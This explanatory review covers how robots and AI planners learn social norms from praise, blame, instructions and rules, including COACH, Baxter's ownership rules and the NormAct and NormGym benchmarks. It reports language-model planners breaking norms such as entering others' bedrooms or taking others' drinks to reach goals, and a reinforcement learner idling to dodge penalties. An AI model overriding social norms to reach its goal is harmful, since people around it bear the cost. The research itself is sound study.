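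The advantage therefore explains why tutors praise a mediocre action that improves on a bad habit, react more strongly to bigger changes, and stop praising behaviour that has become normal. It fits the details of the dog experiment less well. A dog that repeated its usual detour should have received feedback of about 0, but participants gave it −18.3. They may have been judging the dog against the goal they had set for it as well as against its past behaviour.

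MacGlashan and colleagues built this idea into a learning program called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). In an ordinary actor-critic program, one part, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates how much better or worse they turned out than expected. COACH replaces the critic with the tutor. After each piece of feedback f, it changes the numbers θ that control the robot's behaviour:

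Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability that the robot takes action a in state s, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which changing θ would make that action more likely. The learning rate α sets the size of the change. Praise makes the action more likely and blame makes it less likely. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the robot getting less feedback on actions it takes less often.

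If the robot has one adjustable number, θ, its probability of asking first might be 1/(1 + e^−θ). The fraction in the update is then 1 minus that probability. If θ starts at 0, the robot asks first half the time. With α = 1, one "good" worth +1 raises θ to 0.5 and the probability to about 62%. A second "good" raises the probability to about 71%. If the tutor then says nothing, f is 0 and the probability stays at 71%.

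MacGlashan and colleagues report a robot example in which TAMER could unlearn a behaviour because the trainer cut back on praise. COACH addresses this by treating the trainer's silence as a signal to carry on as before.

Feedback equal to the advantage also gives the robot no reason to walk in loops, because praise and blame cancel out on average while it follows its present policy. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) uses this fact to prove that a version of COACH called E-COACH converges, meaning that its behaviour eventually settles down. MacGlashan and colleagues show that COACH converges under such feedback to a local optimum, a policy that small changes cannot improve. In practice, tutors can only estimate the robot's policy by watching it, and those who praise every step onto the path would still teach COACH some wrong steps.

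Like TAMER, COACH applies each reaction to what happened shortly before it. It also keeps a fading record of earlier actions, called an eligibility trace, so feedback can affect those too. The best delay depends on the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) reports that the original researchers used 0.2 seconds, while just over a second worked for its own trainers. In its version of COACH, feedback is −1, 0 or 1, which gives the direction of the change but not how much better the action was.

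MacGlashan and colleagues tested the method on a real machine by training a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, in five behaviours. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds using noisy information from its camera images, which the trainer could not see. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* also compares COACH with other methods in a simple task, but the feedback was simulated, so the comparison can show how the programs handle a given kind of feedback but not how often people give it.

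COACH gets some of the benefits of the message reading without inferring anything about the tutor. It has no list of policies the tutor might want and does not estimate why an action was good. If the mother in the kitchen scolded a COACH robot for climbing onto the chair, the robot would become less likely to climb, but it could not work out that she was worried about the knife.

### Teaching norms by telling and judging

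In most of these experiments, people taught routes and movements. Norms are harder to teach with praise and blame alone, because the right action often depends on facts that can't be learned from a "no". In 2020, Bertram Malle and colleagues proposed a general method for teaching norms to robots. In later studies, Vivienne Chi and Malle looked at how people teach norms when they can give instructions as well as feedback.

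Their participants taught a simulated healthcare robot. They could instruct it, by telling it what to do in a given situation, or let it propose an action and then judge the proposal. Tutors can probably tell from these proposals how well a robot is learning, since people's ratings of a dog's ability in the dog experiments closely followed its performance.

Tutors have good reasons to combine instructions and judgements. Suppose a patient is asleep when their medicine is due, and the robot has four options that seem equally likely to be right. An instruction settles the question at once, while a "no" to one proposal still leaves three options. But after giving an instruction, the tutor doesn't know whether the robot has understood it. Asking for a proposal in a slightly different situation, such as when the medicine is urgent, would reveal whether the robot had learned to let patients sleep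 or had only memorized one answer.

Instructions are clearly messages too, since "let her sleep" gives the robot no reward. If people switch freely between instructions and judgements, they probably see both as ways to tell the robot what to do. A program that treats judgements as rewards would need a separate method for learning from instructions.

Eric Rosen and colleagues (2022) built a learner that uses both praise and instruction to infer a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. It treats both as evidence about which reward function would explain the tutor's teaching, rather than taking praise as the reward itself.

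If a tutor tells a robot to let a sleeping patient rest, this suggests that waiting has a higher reward than any other option. If the tutor says "bad" when the robot proposes leaving the medicine by the bed, this suggests that leaving it there has a low reward, without indicating which option is best. A learner can search for a reward function that fits both pieces of evidence. If the function depends on features of the situation, such as whether the patient is asleep and how urgent the medicine is, it can guide the robot in combinations of these features that nobody has taught it.

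However, writing a norm as a reward function loses several things, including the difference between prohibiting an action and penalizing it. Suppose a robot loses 2 points for entering a patient's room without knocking and gains 3 for bringing a blanket a minute sooner. The robot will walk straight in. Its makers could raise the penalty, but under the norm, people usually can't skip knocking whenever they would gain slightly more by doing so.

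People break this norm in an emergency. They can then explain that saving the patient mattered more than privacy, and perhaps apologize for bursting in. A reward function that adds everything into one total leads to the same action, but the total doesn't show that two norms conflicted or which one was overridden.

A low number is also ambiguous. It could mean that an action is forbidden, or that it is allowed but not very useful. It could come from a demand that everyone on the ward makes of each other or from one tutor's dislike of noise, and Malle's definition of a norm depends on that difference. Logical rules can mark an action as forbidden, permitted or required, so they keep more of these distinctions.

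### A supervised robot in a classroom game

Judging proposals also lets the tutor reject a bad idea before the robot acts on it, which is an advantage when the robot works with vulnerable people. Emmanuel Senft and colleagues (2019) used a method of this kind, SPARC (Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies), in a field study with a robot that taught children.

The children played an educational game about what animals eat, and the robot could offer hints and encouragement. A person supervised the robot from a tablet and could approve or correct the actions it proposed, or choose an action without waiting for a proposal. The robot learned from these decisions which actions suited which situations, so it could propose better ones as the study went on.

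The study involved 75 children. Some played with the supervised robot, some with a robot that acted alone using what it had learned, and some with a passive robot that did not give this kind of support. The robot acting alone chose a mix of actions broadly similar to the supervisor's.

A similar mix of actions is weaker evidence than agreement in each situation, since a robot could give the right amount of encouragement at the wrong moments. Agreement in each situation is hard to measure in a field study, because every child plays differently and the robot's earlier actions affect what the child does next. Researchers could instead show the supervisor recordings of the robot acting alone, pause them before each action, and ask what the robot should do.

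SPARC avoids the problem of loops, because the supervisor's approval means "do this now" and the robot has no total reward to maximize. But the robot learns how this particular supervisor tends to act. If the supervisor praised quick children more often than slow ones, the robot would probably learn to do the same, and it would have no way to learn from its training whether this was good teaching or an unfair habit.

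### Knowing what a tutor wants

A robot that treats praise as a message is considerably better for the people who live with it than one that treats praise as a reward. It could still leave Casey's mug alone a month after anyone last praised it for doing so, even with nobody at home, whereas the other robot might stop, depending on how it responds to a lack of praise.

But a learner can know what a tutor wants without wanting it too. A burglar, for example, could understand Casey's objections and use them to decide which evening to break in. The action-signalling learner first estimates which action the tutor considers correct, then takes it because its programmers added a step that makes it do so. In the 2015 paper, Ho and colleagues explicitly assume that teachers expect the learner to be motivated to act correctly.

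Some programs adopt the reward function they infer from the tutor. The program then chooses its actions according to those rewards, and can keep pursuing them without further approval from the tutor. Ho and colleagues describe learning algorithms of this kind, which come closest to their idea of reward update.

Even then, a program that always adopts its tutor's rewards would adopt a careless tutor's preferences as readily as a considerate one's. Ho and colleagues suggest that children are more selective. Children may be predisposed to trust their parents, or may copy the food preferences of adults who look healthy. Allen's mentor had judgement worth adopting, but Allen knew what his mentor wanted and followed the advice before he cared for short sentences.

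## From "that's mine" to a general rule

A robot that treats "Don't, that's Casey's!" as a punishment loses the reason for the objection, which is that the object belongs to Casey. Tan and colleagues taught a robot at Yale University that can keep this reason, because its program stores what it learns about ownership as explicit rules. The robot was a Baxter, a two-armed industrial model, and it worked with blocks on a table.

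### Rules, permissions and owners

Baxter's program keeps a list of general rules, a list of permissions for single objects, and a record of who probably owns what.

A general rule looks like this:

`forbid trash if ownedBy any`

Here "trash" means throwing something away and "any" means any person the robot knows about, so the rule forbids throwing away things that have an owner. Conditions can also refer to an object's colour or the area it is in. Every rule forbids an action, and any action not forbidden is allowed. The robot therefore cannot store a duty, such as returning a borrowed pen.

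A permission allows or forbids one action on one object. The program uses permissions as examples to learn rules from, and they can also record exceptions. For example, Blake might let the robot handle all of Blake's things except a favourite pencil. The robot checks the list of permissions before it acts.

The ownership record gives the probability that each person owns each object. The probabilities for one object can add up to more than 1, because people can own things together. If Alexis and Blake both claim a book, the program records them as joint owners. If nobody has claimed an object, the program estimates its probabilities from claimed objects, using position, colour and how recently each person handled the object.

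When the robot is unsure who owns something, it is also unsure whether a rule applies. Suppose Alexis is the only person it knows, and it is 75% sure that a wallet belongs to Alexis. There is then a 0.75 probability that the rule forbids throwing the wallet away. The robot obeys the rule if this probability is above a threshold set by the user, so it leaves the wallet alone at a threshold of 0.7 and throws it away at 0.8.

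### Learning a rule from corrections

When a tutor forbids an action on some object, the program searches for a rule that would have forbidden it. It starts with a rule that forbids the action on everything, then tries adding conditions. Among the rules that still cover this object, it looks for the one that forbids the fewest objects the tutor has allowed. If that number is low enough, the program adopts the rule and deletes any others that have become redundant.

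When a tutor allows something that a rule forbids, the program makes an exception. It looks for a narrower version of the rule that covers the allowed object but as few forbidden ones as possible, and subtracts that version from the original. If a rule forbids an allowed action with a probability of 0.75, the program counts this as three quarters of a mistake.

In one demonstration, Baxter knew from the start who owned each block. Tan and colleagues report the corrections it received and the rule it ended with, and their algorithms suggest how it got from one to the other:

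1. The tutor forbids Baxter to pick up object 2, which belongs to Xuan. Nobody has allowed anything yet, so the broadest rule, `forbid pickUp`, makes no mistakes and needs no conditions.
2. The tutor forbids it to pick up two more objects that have owners. The rule already covers them.
3. The tutor allows it to pick up object 3, which has no owner. The program needs a condition that separates object 3 from the forbidden objects, and having no owner is one. Subtracting the unowned objects leaves `forbid pickUp if ownedBy any`.
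4. Someone asks Baxter to pick up object 4, which also belongs to Xuan. Baxter refuses, although nobody has told it anything about picking up object 4.

Baxter would have refused in the last step even if it had learned a rule about Xuan's things alone, so the refusal is not enough to tell which rule it learned. However, anyone can check by reading Baxter's list of rules. With Nexi or Cobot, one would have to try many situations to find out how far the lesson extended.

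People can also read the list to see when a robot has learned the wrong rule. If the forbidden blocks had all been red and object 3 had been blue, a rule against picking up red things would have fitted the corrections just as well.

### Narrowing a spoken rule

A tutor can also state a rule outright. Before adopting it, the program compares it with the permissions it already has and narrows it if they conflict. Tan and colleagues justify this with the work of Paul Grice, a philosopher of language who held that people in conversation normally give as much information as the listener needs and stay relevant. Someone who shouts "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean only "while I'm using it" and leave that condition to context. They almost never mean "Don't touch anyone's stuff!", since they could easily have said so. The program therefore assumes that a spoken rule may be too broad, but not that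 it is too narrow.

Suppose Casey has let the robot carry cups from the kitchen table, and later says "Don't pick up my things!" Taken literally, the new rule would forbid what Casey allowed. The program adds conditions to the rule, such as the object being in Casey's study, until the conflict is small enough. It handles general permissions similarly. If Casey says "You can pick up my things", the program first narrows the permission to avoid known prohibitions, then subtracts the result from its existing rules.

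The robot can narrow the rule only if it already has relevant examples. If it had no examples of Casey giving permission, it would adopt the shouted rule as stated and follow it even when Casey would be glad of some help.

### Working out an owner from a prohibition

The same rules let the robot draw conclusions about owners. If it knows that it may not throw away owned things, and someone stops it from throwing away a box, the box probably belongs to somebody. The program calculates this with Bayes' rule:

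P(owned | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned) × P(owned) / P(forbidden)

Suppose Casey is the only person the robot knows, and the robot thinks there is a 0.3 probability that the box is Casey's. If its only rule against throwing things away is the one about owned things, it also expects throwing the box away to be forbidden with a probability of 0.3. P(forbidden | owned) is 1, so after a single prohibition, the robot's probability that the box is Casey's rises to (1 × 0.3)/0.3, or 1.

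Now suppose a second rule forbids throwing away red things, and in poor light the robot is 40% sure the box is red. The probability that neither rule applies to the box is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so P(forbidden) is 0.58. The probability that Casey owns the box becomes 0.3/0.58, or about 0.52. It rises less than before because the box's colour might explain the prohibition instead.

This calculation assumes that the two rules apply independently. Tan and colleagues give no formula for combining rules, but they describe their system as similar to ProbLog, a programming language for reasoning with uncertain facts. *On the Implementation of the Probabilistic Logic Programming Language ProbLog* (2010) explains that ProbLog treats these facts as independent and computes the probability that a conclusion can be proved from them. Here, that probability is 0.58. A program that used only the larger of the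 two probabilities would get 0.4 for P(forbidden) and 0.75 for Casey's ownership.

*Bayesian Logic Programs* notes that a similar calculation, called noisy-or, assumes the list of possible causes is complete. A robot's list of rules would rarely be complete. Somebody might stop the robot from throwing away the box because the box contains old batteries. If the robot had no rule about batteries, it would conclude that the box has an owner.

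An unexpected prohibition might therefore mean either that the object has an owner or that the robot is missing a rule. If more than 10% of the permissions the program has received conflict with its rules, it searches for new rules. Otherwise, it updates its estimates of who owns what. For example, one conflict among 20 permissions (5%) would lead it to update those estimates, while three (15%) would start a search for new rules. Tan and colleagues call this a heuristic, which they used because they had no principled way to say in advance how probable each rule was. The program also excludes these inferred owners from its rule learning, so that it does not treat its own guesses as new evidence.

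### Twenty simulated blocks

Tan and colleagues tested the learning in a simulation with 20 coloured blocks and three people. Each person owned five blocks, and the other five had no owner. The program had to learn three rules from permissions alone: not to throw away anything owned, not to pick up anything belonging to the second person, and not to collect anything red. The researchers gave it permissions for all, half or a quarter of the blocks. One passage of the paper gives the middle figure as 75%, but the results use half. The program's information about who owned each block was either certain or only 40% to 80% certain.

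| Share of blocks with permissions | Accuracy, owners certain | F1, owners certain | Accuracy, owners uncertain | F1, owners uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.889 | 0.840 |
| Half | 0.945 | 0.875 | 0.842 | 0.724 |
| A quarter | 0.787 | 0.523 | 0.761 | 0.519 |

Accuracy is the share of permissions that the learned rules predicted correctly. A program that learned nothing and predicted that everything was allowed would be 58.3% accurate. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the rules identify most of the real prohibitions and predict few false ones, so the program that allows everything scores 0. By this measure, the rules learned from a quarter of the blocks were much weaker than their accuracy of about 77% suggests.

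The researchers also read the rules the program had learned. When the program knew the owners and had permissions for at least half the blocks, its rules generally meant the same as the real ones. With less information, they often differed considerably, even when they predicted many permissions correctly. A tutor could correct such a rule by stating the right one. Tan and colleagues expect this would improve the results, but they did not use spoken rules in this experiment.

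In another test, the program learned the owners of half the blocks and had to predict the rest. It was about 90% accurate whether or not it also inferred owners from prohibitions. The inference added little because the researchers supplied the owners along with the permissions. They report that the program found the correct owners when they supplied only permissions, but they give no figures. The setup also made prediction fairly easy, since each person's blocks lay close together and owners handled their own blocks about a hundred times as often as other people did.

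In the last simulation, the one closest to a household chore, the program had to collect or throw away every block unless a rule forbade it. It started with no rules and no knowledge of the owners, and received a correction whenever it wrongly acted or wrongly held back. It averaged 6.32 mistakes when throwing blocks away, compared with 15 for a program that assumed everything was allowed. When collecting them, it averaged 6.30, compared with 8.75.

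If nobody corrected the program, it treated its judgment of the action as correct and stored it as another example. That was safe in the simulation, where every mistake brought a correction. In a house, the robot might throw away Casey's letter while everyone was out, and treat the lack of correction as evidence that it is allowed to throw away letters.

### Baxter refuses

Tan and colleagues filmed the physical robot in three scenes, including the series of corrections above. In another scene, Xuan Tan asked Baxter to clear the table and stopped it when it went to discard a red block, saying "No Baxter, that's mine!" The program treated this as a claim to the block, a prohibition on throwing it away, and a rule against throwing away Tan's things. According to Science News' *This robot learned not to mess with other people's stuff*, Tan had earlier played with only the red blocks. Baxter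 predicted that the other red blocks were also Tan's and cleared away everything else.

Jake Brawer, another researcher, then told Baxter to throw out a red block. It answered, "Sorry, I am forbidden to throw it away if it is owned by Xuan." Brawer claimed the block as his alone and repeated the command. The rule about Tan's things no longer applied, so Baxter threw the block away.

Baxter refused Brawer after combining a rule it had learned from Tan with a guess about who owned the block. Nobody had rewarded it for refusing him or scolded it for obeying him. Its spoken reason closely follows the wording of the stored rule and adds nothing to it. Baxter has no information about why people mind losing their things.

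Baxter also took Brawer's word that the block was his, so anyone willing to lie could have got rid of Tan's block. A film of three scenes can show that the parts work together, but not how often they would fail with other people. Matthias Scheutz, who studies human–robot interaction at Tufts University and was not involved in the work, told Science News it was a good "first stab". He said it was an open question how well it would work beyond blocks on a table.

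Newer systems have made progress in identifying owners. Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Is This?*, point out that earlier methods, including Tan's, rely mainly on observable signals such as who used something last, and so have trouble telling an owner from a borrower. Their program gives a language model each person's household role, occupation, and history of using the object, and asks people only when several owners remain plausible. In a simulated home, its subset accuracy, which counts an answer as right only if it names exactly the right set of owners, was 0.988. *COOL* (2026) describes a robot that remembers which people it has seen with which objects and works out the owner when someone asks, so its answer can change as it sees more. These systems help a robot act on requests like "bring me my cup", but identifying the cup's owner does not establish what the robot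 may do with it.

### Norms taught in sentences

Baxter treats whatever its tutor forbids as forbidden, regardless of how many other people agree or what they usually do. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2021) describes a program that records both. The program has no body and learns from written sentences such as "You should not eat in the bathroom" and "People often cry at funerals".

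The program stores each norm as a frame, a form with four slots:

- the behaviour, such as eating
- the context, such as a bus
- the evaluation: obligatory, optional or impermissible
- the prevalence, from "continuously" to "never"

The last two slots are separate because people often do what they condemn. Cheating, for example, is common, but few people think it is permissible. Malle and colleagues count something as a norm only if people both demand it and follow it. Olson and Forbus drop the second condition, so their program can record a norm that many people break.

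Words such as "should", "must not" and "may" determine the evaluation. The program takes "You can eat on the bus" to mean that eating there is optional. As with Baxter, the justification comes from Grice. Someone who thought eating was obligatory would have used a stronger word.

People also contradict each other, and the program combines their statements using Dempster–Shafer theory, a way of weighing evidence that can leave some belief unassigned. For each sentence, the program puts 0.9 of the weight on one evaluation and leaves 0.1 unassigned, because trust in a speaker is never complete. To combine two sentences, it multiplies their weights, discards the products of contradictory evaluations, and rescales the rest to add up to 1.

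Suppose a bus driver says "You may eat on the bus" and a friend says "You should not eat on the bus". "Optional" gets 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, "impermissible" also gets 0.09, and 0.01 remains unassigned. The product of the two contradictory evaluations, 0.81, is discarded. After rescaling, each evaluation has about 0.47 and about 0.05 is unassigned. If the friend had agreed with the driver, "optional" would have reached 0.99.

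In Olson and Forbus's example, a second friend also objects to eating on the bus, a stranger recommends it, and a sign permits it. "Optional" and "impermissible" again end up with almost equal support, and very little support remains unassigned. The program can therefore distinguish a dispute from a lack of information. By default it counts a norm as believed only when its support reaches about 0.9, so neither would qualify here. It gives the driver, the stranger and the sign equal weight, although a passenger would probably trust the driver and the sign more.

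Olson and Forbus tested the program on 100 sentences that introduced norms and 135 that did not. It recognized all 100 and wrongly flagged four of the others, for an F1 score of 0.98. It also answered all 47 questions about what people should do and all 47 about what they usually do. The researchers wrote or simplified many of the sentences themselves and made sure that the set included each pattern the program could recognize. The scores therefore show that the parts work as intended on suitable sentences, but not how the program would handle ordinary conversation.

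Ordinary conversation may also contain few such sentences. Malle and colleagues note that signs stating norms are rare and that spoken instructions may be even rarer.

The program also accepts whatever its teachers agree on. Olson and Forbus admit that it has no way to criticize a norm, so it could learn racial stereotypes or outdated standards for women and men. They argue that an agent would need moral standards that do not depend on local custom, and leave open whether these would come from reason, emotion or something else.

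### Norms that change with the room

Baxter's rules can mention the area an object is in, but they depend on the robot knowing which area that is. In *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts* (2017), Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle studied what happens when a learner is unsure where it is.

They first showed 100 people pictures of everyday scenes, such as a library and a jogging path, and asked them to type what one is allowed, not allowed or supposed to do there. Among the actions people named most often, 95% of those one is supposed to do and 84% of those one is allowed to do came up for only one of the eight scenes. Another 360 people then judged whether particular actions were permitted, prescribed or prohibited in each scene.

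Sarathy and colleagues represent a norm as an action that is obligatory, forbidden or permissible in a given context, together with an interval [α, β] between 0 and 1. The centre of the interval estimates how far the community endorses the norm, and the interval is wider when the learner has less evidence. If the learner knows nothing about a norm, the interval is [0, 1].

With each new judgement, the program moves both ends of the interval towards 1 for a "yes" or towards 0 for a "no". If each new judgement carries a tenth of the weight, a first "yes" changes [0, 1] to [0.1, 1], a second gives [0.19, 1], and a "no" then gives about [0.17, 0.9]. The interval gets narrower each time, even when people disagree.

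The researchers ran the program as two simulated agents that moved from a library into a boardroom, and used the participants' answers as the agents' observations. Agent 1 always knew which room it was in. Agent 2 was unsure near the door, so it counted its observations there partly towards both rooms.

| Is it permitted? | Share of people who said yes | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
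| Talking in the library | 0.42 | [0.27, 0.64] | [0.57, 0.78] |
| Talking in the boardroom | 1.0 | [0.62, 1.0] | [0.69, 0.91] |
| Walking in the library | 0.91 | [0.57, 0.94] | [0.45, 0.67] |
| Walking in the boardroom | 0.32 | [0.21, 0.57] | [0.33, 0.55] |
| Using computers in the boardroom | no data | [0, 1] | [0.13, 0.99] |

For all ten norms with data, Agent 1's interval contained the share of people who said yes. Agent 2's did for only four, although some of its misses were tiny. Most of Agent 2's intervals were narrower than Agent 1's because it used the observations near the door twice. It also drew a weak conclusion about computers in the boardroom, where nobody had been asked about them. These results come from single runs with two rooms, but the same problem would affect any robot that learns a rule for one place and misjudges where that place ends.

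This program learns from many people, so it comes closer than Baxter to learning a norm that a group shares. However, if it learned by watching, it would count anyone who was quiet in a library as endorsing the rule to be quiet, even someone who was quiet only because they had nobody to talk to. Olson and Forbus avoid this confusion by using separate slots for what people do and what they approve of, but somebody has to state the difference in words.

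### What the designers supplied

All three programs learned which actions a norm covers and under which conditions, but only in terms their designers had provided. Baxter could combine ownership, colour and area into a rule that no one had written for it, but it could not learn "Don't touch my stuff while I'm using it" unless its vocabulary already included a condition for being in use. Tan and colleagues also mention that their rules cannot yet express borrowing.

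The designers also supplied the idea of "forbidden", so the experiments with Baxter do not test how a learner could acquire it. When Tan says "that's mine", the program already has a category of forbidden actions to apply to the remark. A child who is stopped from grabbing a toy may first have to discover that some actions are wrong, not just difficult to complete.

Baxter's category is also cruder than people's. Malle and colleagues found that people broadly agree on how to rank terms of prohibition by strength, from "frowned upon" to "forbidden". The probability that Baxter attaches to a prohibition measures only how likely the rule is to apply. If the robot is 75% sure that Alexis owns both a wallet and a paper cup, it treats the two objects alike, although throwing away the wallet would be a much worse mistake.

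Finally, the designers built in Baxter's obedience. Once the probability that an action is forbidden exceeds the threshold, Baxter won't do it, however useful it would be. If the prohibition were a penalty in a reward function, a large enough gain could outweigh it. Baxter's refusals are therefore dependable, but it can't make exceptions in emergencies, and Tan and colleagues list conflicts between norms and goals among the problems they had not addressed. The user sets the threshold, and no experience with Tan's or Brawer's blocks can change it. If the user set it to 1, Baxter could still learn the rule and work out who owned each block, but the rule would never stop it from throwing one away.

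## Working out unwritten norms from other people's reactions

Baxter started with no rules about other people's things, so it had to learn them from its tutors. A robot that plans with a large language model can follow a norm that nobody in the house has taught it, because such models learn from huge amounts of text, including plenty about manners, house rules and what happens to people who ignore them. Many newer models also interpret images.

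*Multimodal Large Language Models for Real-Time Situated Reasoning* (Abbo, Lenaerts and Belpaeme, 2026) describes a test in which a TurtleBot played the part of a vacuum cleaner in a living room. OpenAI's GPT-4o used the robot's camera images to decide whether it should clean. When someone was watching television, the robot put off cleaning because of the noise. When the person was looking at a phone, it started cleaning, on the grounds that using a phone doesn't require silence. It also held off near a dog, which it might have hurt or frightened.

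Nobody had taught the robot any of this, and it learned nothing from how people reacted. But it had instructions to respect the homeowner's values, which were a strong hint that manners mattered. Abbo and colleagues only observed what the robot did, so we can't tell from the demonstration how often it would judge such situations correctly.

### Knowing a norm without using it

In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether planners of this kind follow familiar norms when nobody mentions them. They built 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of eleven everyday tasks, and in each scene the planner could reach its goal with or without breaking a norm. In one task, the planner plays a thirsty guest in a friend's house, where the drinks belong to someone else. In others, it has to cross a road that has a crosswalk, or collect a parcel where people are queuing.

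Three models attempted every scene under three conditions. In the first, they received only the goal. In the second, they also received a broad reminder, such as "Please follow traffic rules." In the third, they received the specific rule, such as using the crosswalk. The researchers scored the planner's actions, not its explanations, and counted any breach along the way.

| What the planner was told | Followed the norm | Followed the norm and reached the goal |
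| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the goal | 24.7% | 20.3% |
| The goal and a broad reminder | 43.9% | 34.5% |
| The goal and the rule | 63.8% | 50.6% |

When given only the goal, the models reached it in 67.4% of trials. In 779 of those 1,650 trials, almost half, they broke the norm to do so.

The models probably knew most of these norms already. In one task, a model should help a friend find a ball without entering someone else's bedroom. The models stayed out in 0.7% of trials without a reminder and in 71.3% when they were given the rule. To find out why, Zhao and colleagues gave one model, Gemini 3 Pro, different kinds of help. Five general norms from a large database raised its compliance only from 21.6% to 24.5%. A description of the relevant things in the scene, without the rule, raised it to 67.1%. They conclude that the main difficulty is noticing which details of a scene make a norm apply.

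Some of these descriptions gave more help than a plain list of objects would. The one for the bedroom task, for example, included "You need to consider whether you should enter". The researchers also didn't check whether the norms from the database were relevant to the scene. These flaws probably exaggerate the difference, but they are unlikely to account for the whole gap of over 40 points.

The scores also depend on when a task counts as finished. Planners that weren't given the rule never washed their plates after eating some bread, but their only instruction was that they were hungry and wanted the bread. A guest who left the plate until later would also have failed.

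The task with the friend's drinks resembles the case of Casey's mug. When the models received the rule against touching other people's belongings without permission, they followed it every time, compared with 56% without it. But they reached the goal while following the rule in only 59.3% of trials. In another task, the planner had to ask for directions without interrupting a conversation. Stating the rule raised compliance from 68.7% to 92.7%, but the planner both complied and reached its goal less often, in 42.7% of trials instead of 56%. A robot that respects Casey's property in this way might often come back without a drink when it could have asked for one.

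### A café with a hidden rule

When a robot with a language model leaves Casey's mug alone, it could have learned the norm from Casey's reaction or from text the model was trained on years earlier. To test whether a robot can learn from reactions, researchers need norms that can't have been in that text. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore made up 50 arbitrary norms.

A new employee at a care home has to learn where to walk without disturbing residents, when to change the television channel, and how people line up for snacks. Nobody has written these expectations down, so the employee watches other people and notices who gets corrected. A care robot in the same building would have to do something similar.

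NormGym reduces this problem to a grid of squares that represents a place such as a café. The newcomer can move up, down, left or right, or wait. It has two goals, for example to order at the counter and then leave. Five to nine other agents, which follow a script, pursue goals of their own, and the colour of each agent's shirt shows which of three groups it belongs to. One hidden norm applies to everyone. The norms come in four families:

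- Access norms limit where agents may go. For example, everyone must leave by the left door.
- Procedure norms limit how or when agents may move. For example, nobody may move on turns divisible by three.
- Coordination norms set the shape of the queue. For example, it must go one step to the left and then straight away from the counter.
- Allocation norms decide who gets what. For example, agents in orange leave by the left door, those in green by the bottom door, and those in blue by the right door.

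An agent can always break the norm, but a red cross then appears beside it for one step. This is the sanction, and everyone can see it. The newcomer's reward at each step is

R = R_task − λω

Here ω is 1 if the newcomer has just broken the norm and 0 otherwise, and the penalty λ is 20. The task reward, R_task, adds 10 for each goal and subtracts 0.1 for each step and 5 for each collision the newcomer causes.

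Suppose the newcomer orders and leaves by the nearest door in 20 steps. It earns 20 − 2 = 18 if the norm allows that door, and −2 if it doesn't. If the nearest permitted door is 15 steps further away, using it earns 20 − 3.5 = 16.5. An episode lasts at most 100 steps, so a shortcut can never save more than 10 points, while breaking the norm loses 20. A newcomer that seeks only to maximize its reward therefore has an incentive to find the norm and follow it.

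The language models read about the rewards and penalties in their instructions instead of training on them. The instructions also told them to work out the group's norm. At each of 200 steps in the café, the model chose a move and wrote down its best guess at the norm, with a confidence score. Most of the other agents followed the norm, but at least one ignored it so that the model could see others being sanctioned.

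After 200 steps, the model could no longer change its guess. The researchers then tested it with that guess in three new episodes in the café and three in a place it had not seen, such as a bank or a library. They arranged each test so that the shortest route broke the norm. The model succeeded only if it reached both goals without breaking the norm.

### How often the models found the norm

| Newcomer | Success in the café | Success in a new place | Share of goals reached in the café |
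| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B, the best of four smaller models | 3.3% | 4.0% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |

Claude Opus 5 did almost as well in a new place as in the café, so it had learned more than a safe route through one room. The models' ranking also depended on the kind of norm. Opus 5 succeeded in 66.7% of café episodes with queuing norms, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-5.6 Sol did better with allocation norms, at 48.5% compared with 30.3% for Opus 5.

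The human figure uses only the best result for each norm. Fifty people each tried two norms from a set of 25, so each norm had about four attempts. The researchers wanted to show that people could solve the tasks, and the result does show this. A typical person would probably score lower, so we can't use the table to judge how far the models are from ordinary human performance.

Li and colleagues also used the reward to train ordinary reinforcement learners, one for each norm, with a million steps of practice. Without penalties for breaches and collisions, the simpler of two designs reached every goal in the café but succeeded in only 6.7% of episodes, because it kept breaking the norm. With the penalties, it succeeded in 8% and reached only 10.7% of its goals. It spent over half its steps waiting, including every step of about one episode in five, which let it avoid penalties without learning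 which moves caused them.

### Learning from other people's mistakes

Children learn norms partly by noticing what others do and how people react to breaches, but the language models made little use of either kind of evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol graded every guess the models wrote down about the norm, and people who checked 300 of its grades agreed with about 70% of them. The guesses improved most after the newcomer's own breaches, less after other agents' breaches, and hardly at all after other agents followed the norm. The stronger models made most of their progress in the first 50 steps, then kept breaking the norm without improving their guesses much.

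In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 such moves without receiving a sanction. The model kept its guess until it received a sanction itself.

In NormGym, every breach brings a sanction, so one of these moves was enough to show that the guess was wrong. The instructions did not include this rule, and in real life people let many breaches pass. But even if each breach had only a 5% chance of being sanctioned, independent of the others, the chance that 173 in a row would go unpunished would be 0.95¹⁷³, or about 1 in 7,000.

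The way the models received the evidence may explain part of the pattern. Their written memory covered the last ten steps and up to five earlier steps in which the newcomer itself was sanctioned. A sanction on another agent appeared only as a red cross in the current image, and no record of it remained unless the model mentioned it in its notes. Adding these sanctions to the written memory would show how much of the difference comes from the format. The 173 moves are harder to explain this way, because the model received the other agents' positions as text at every step.

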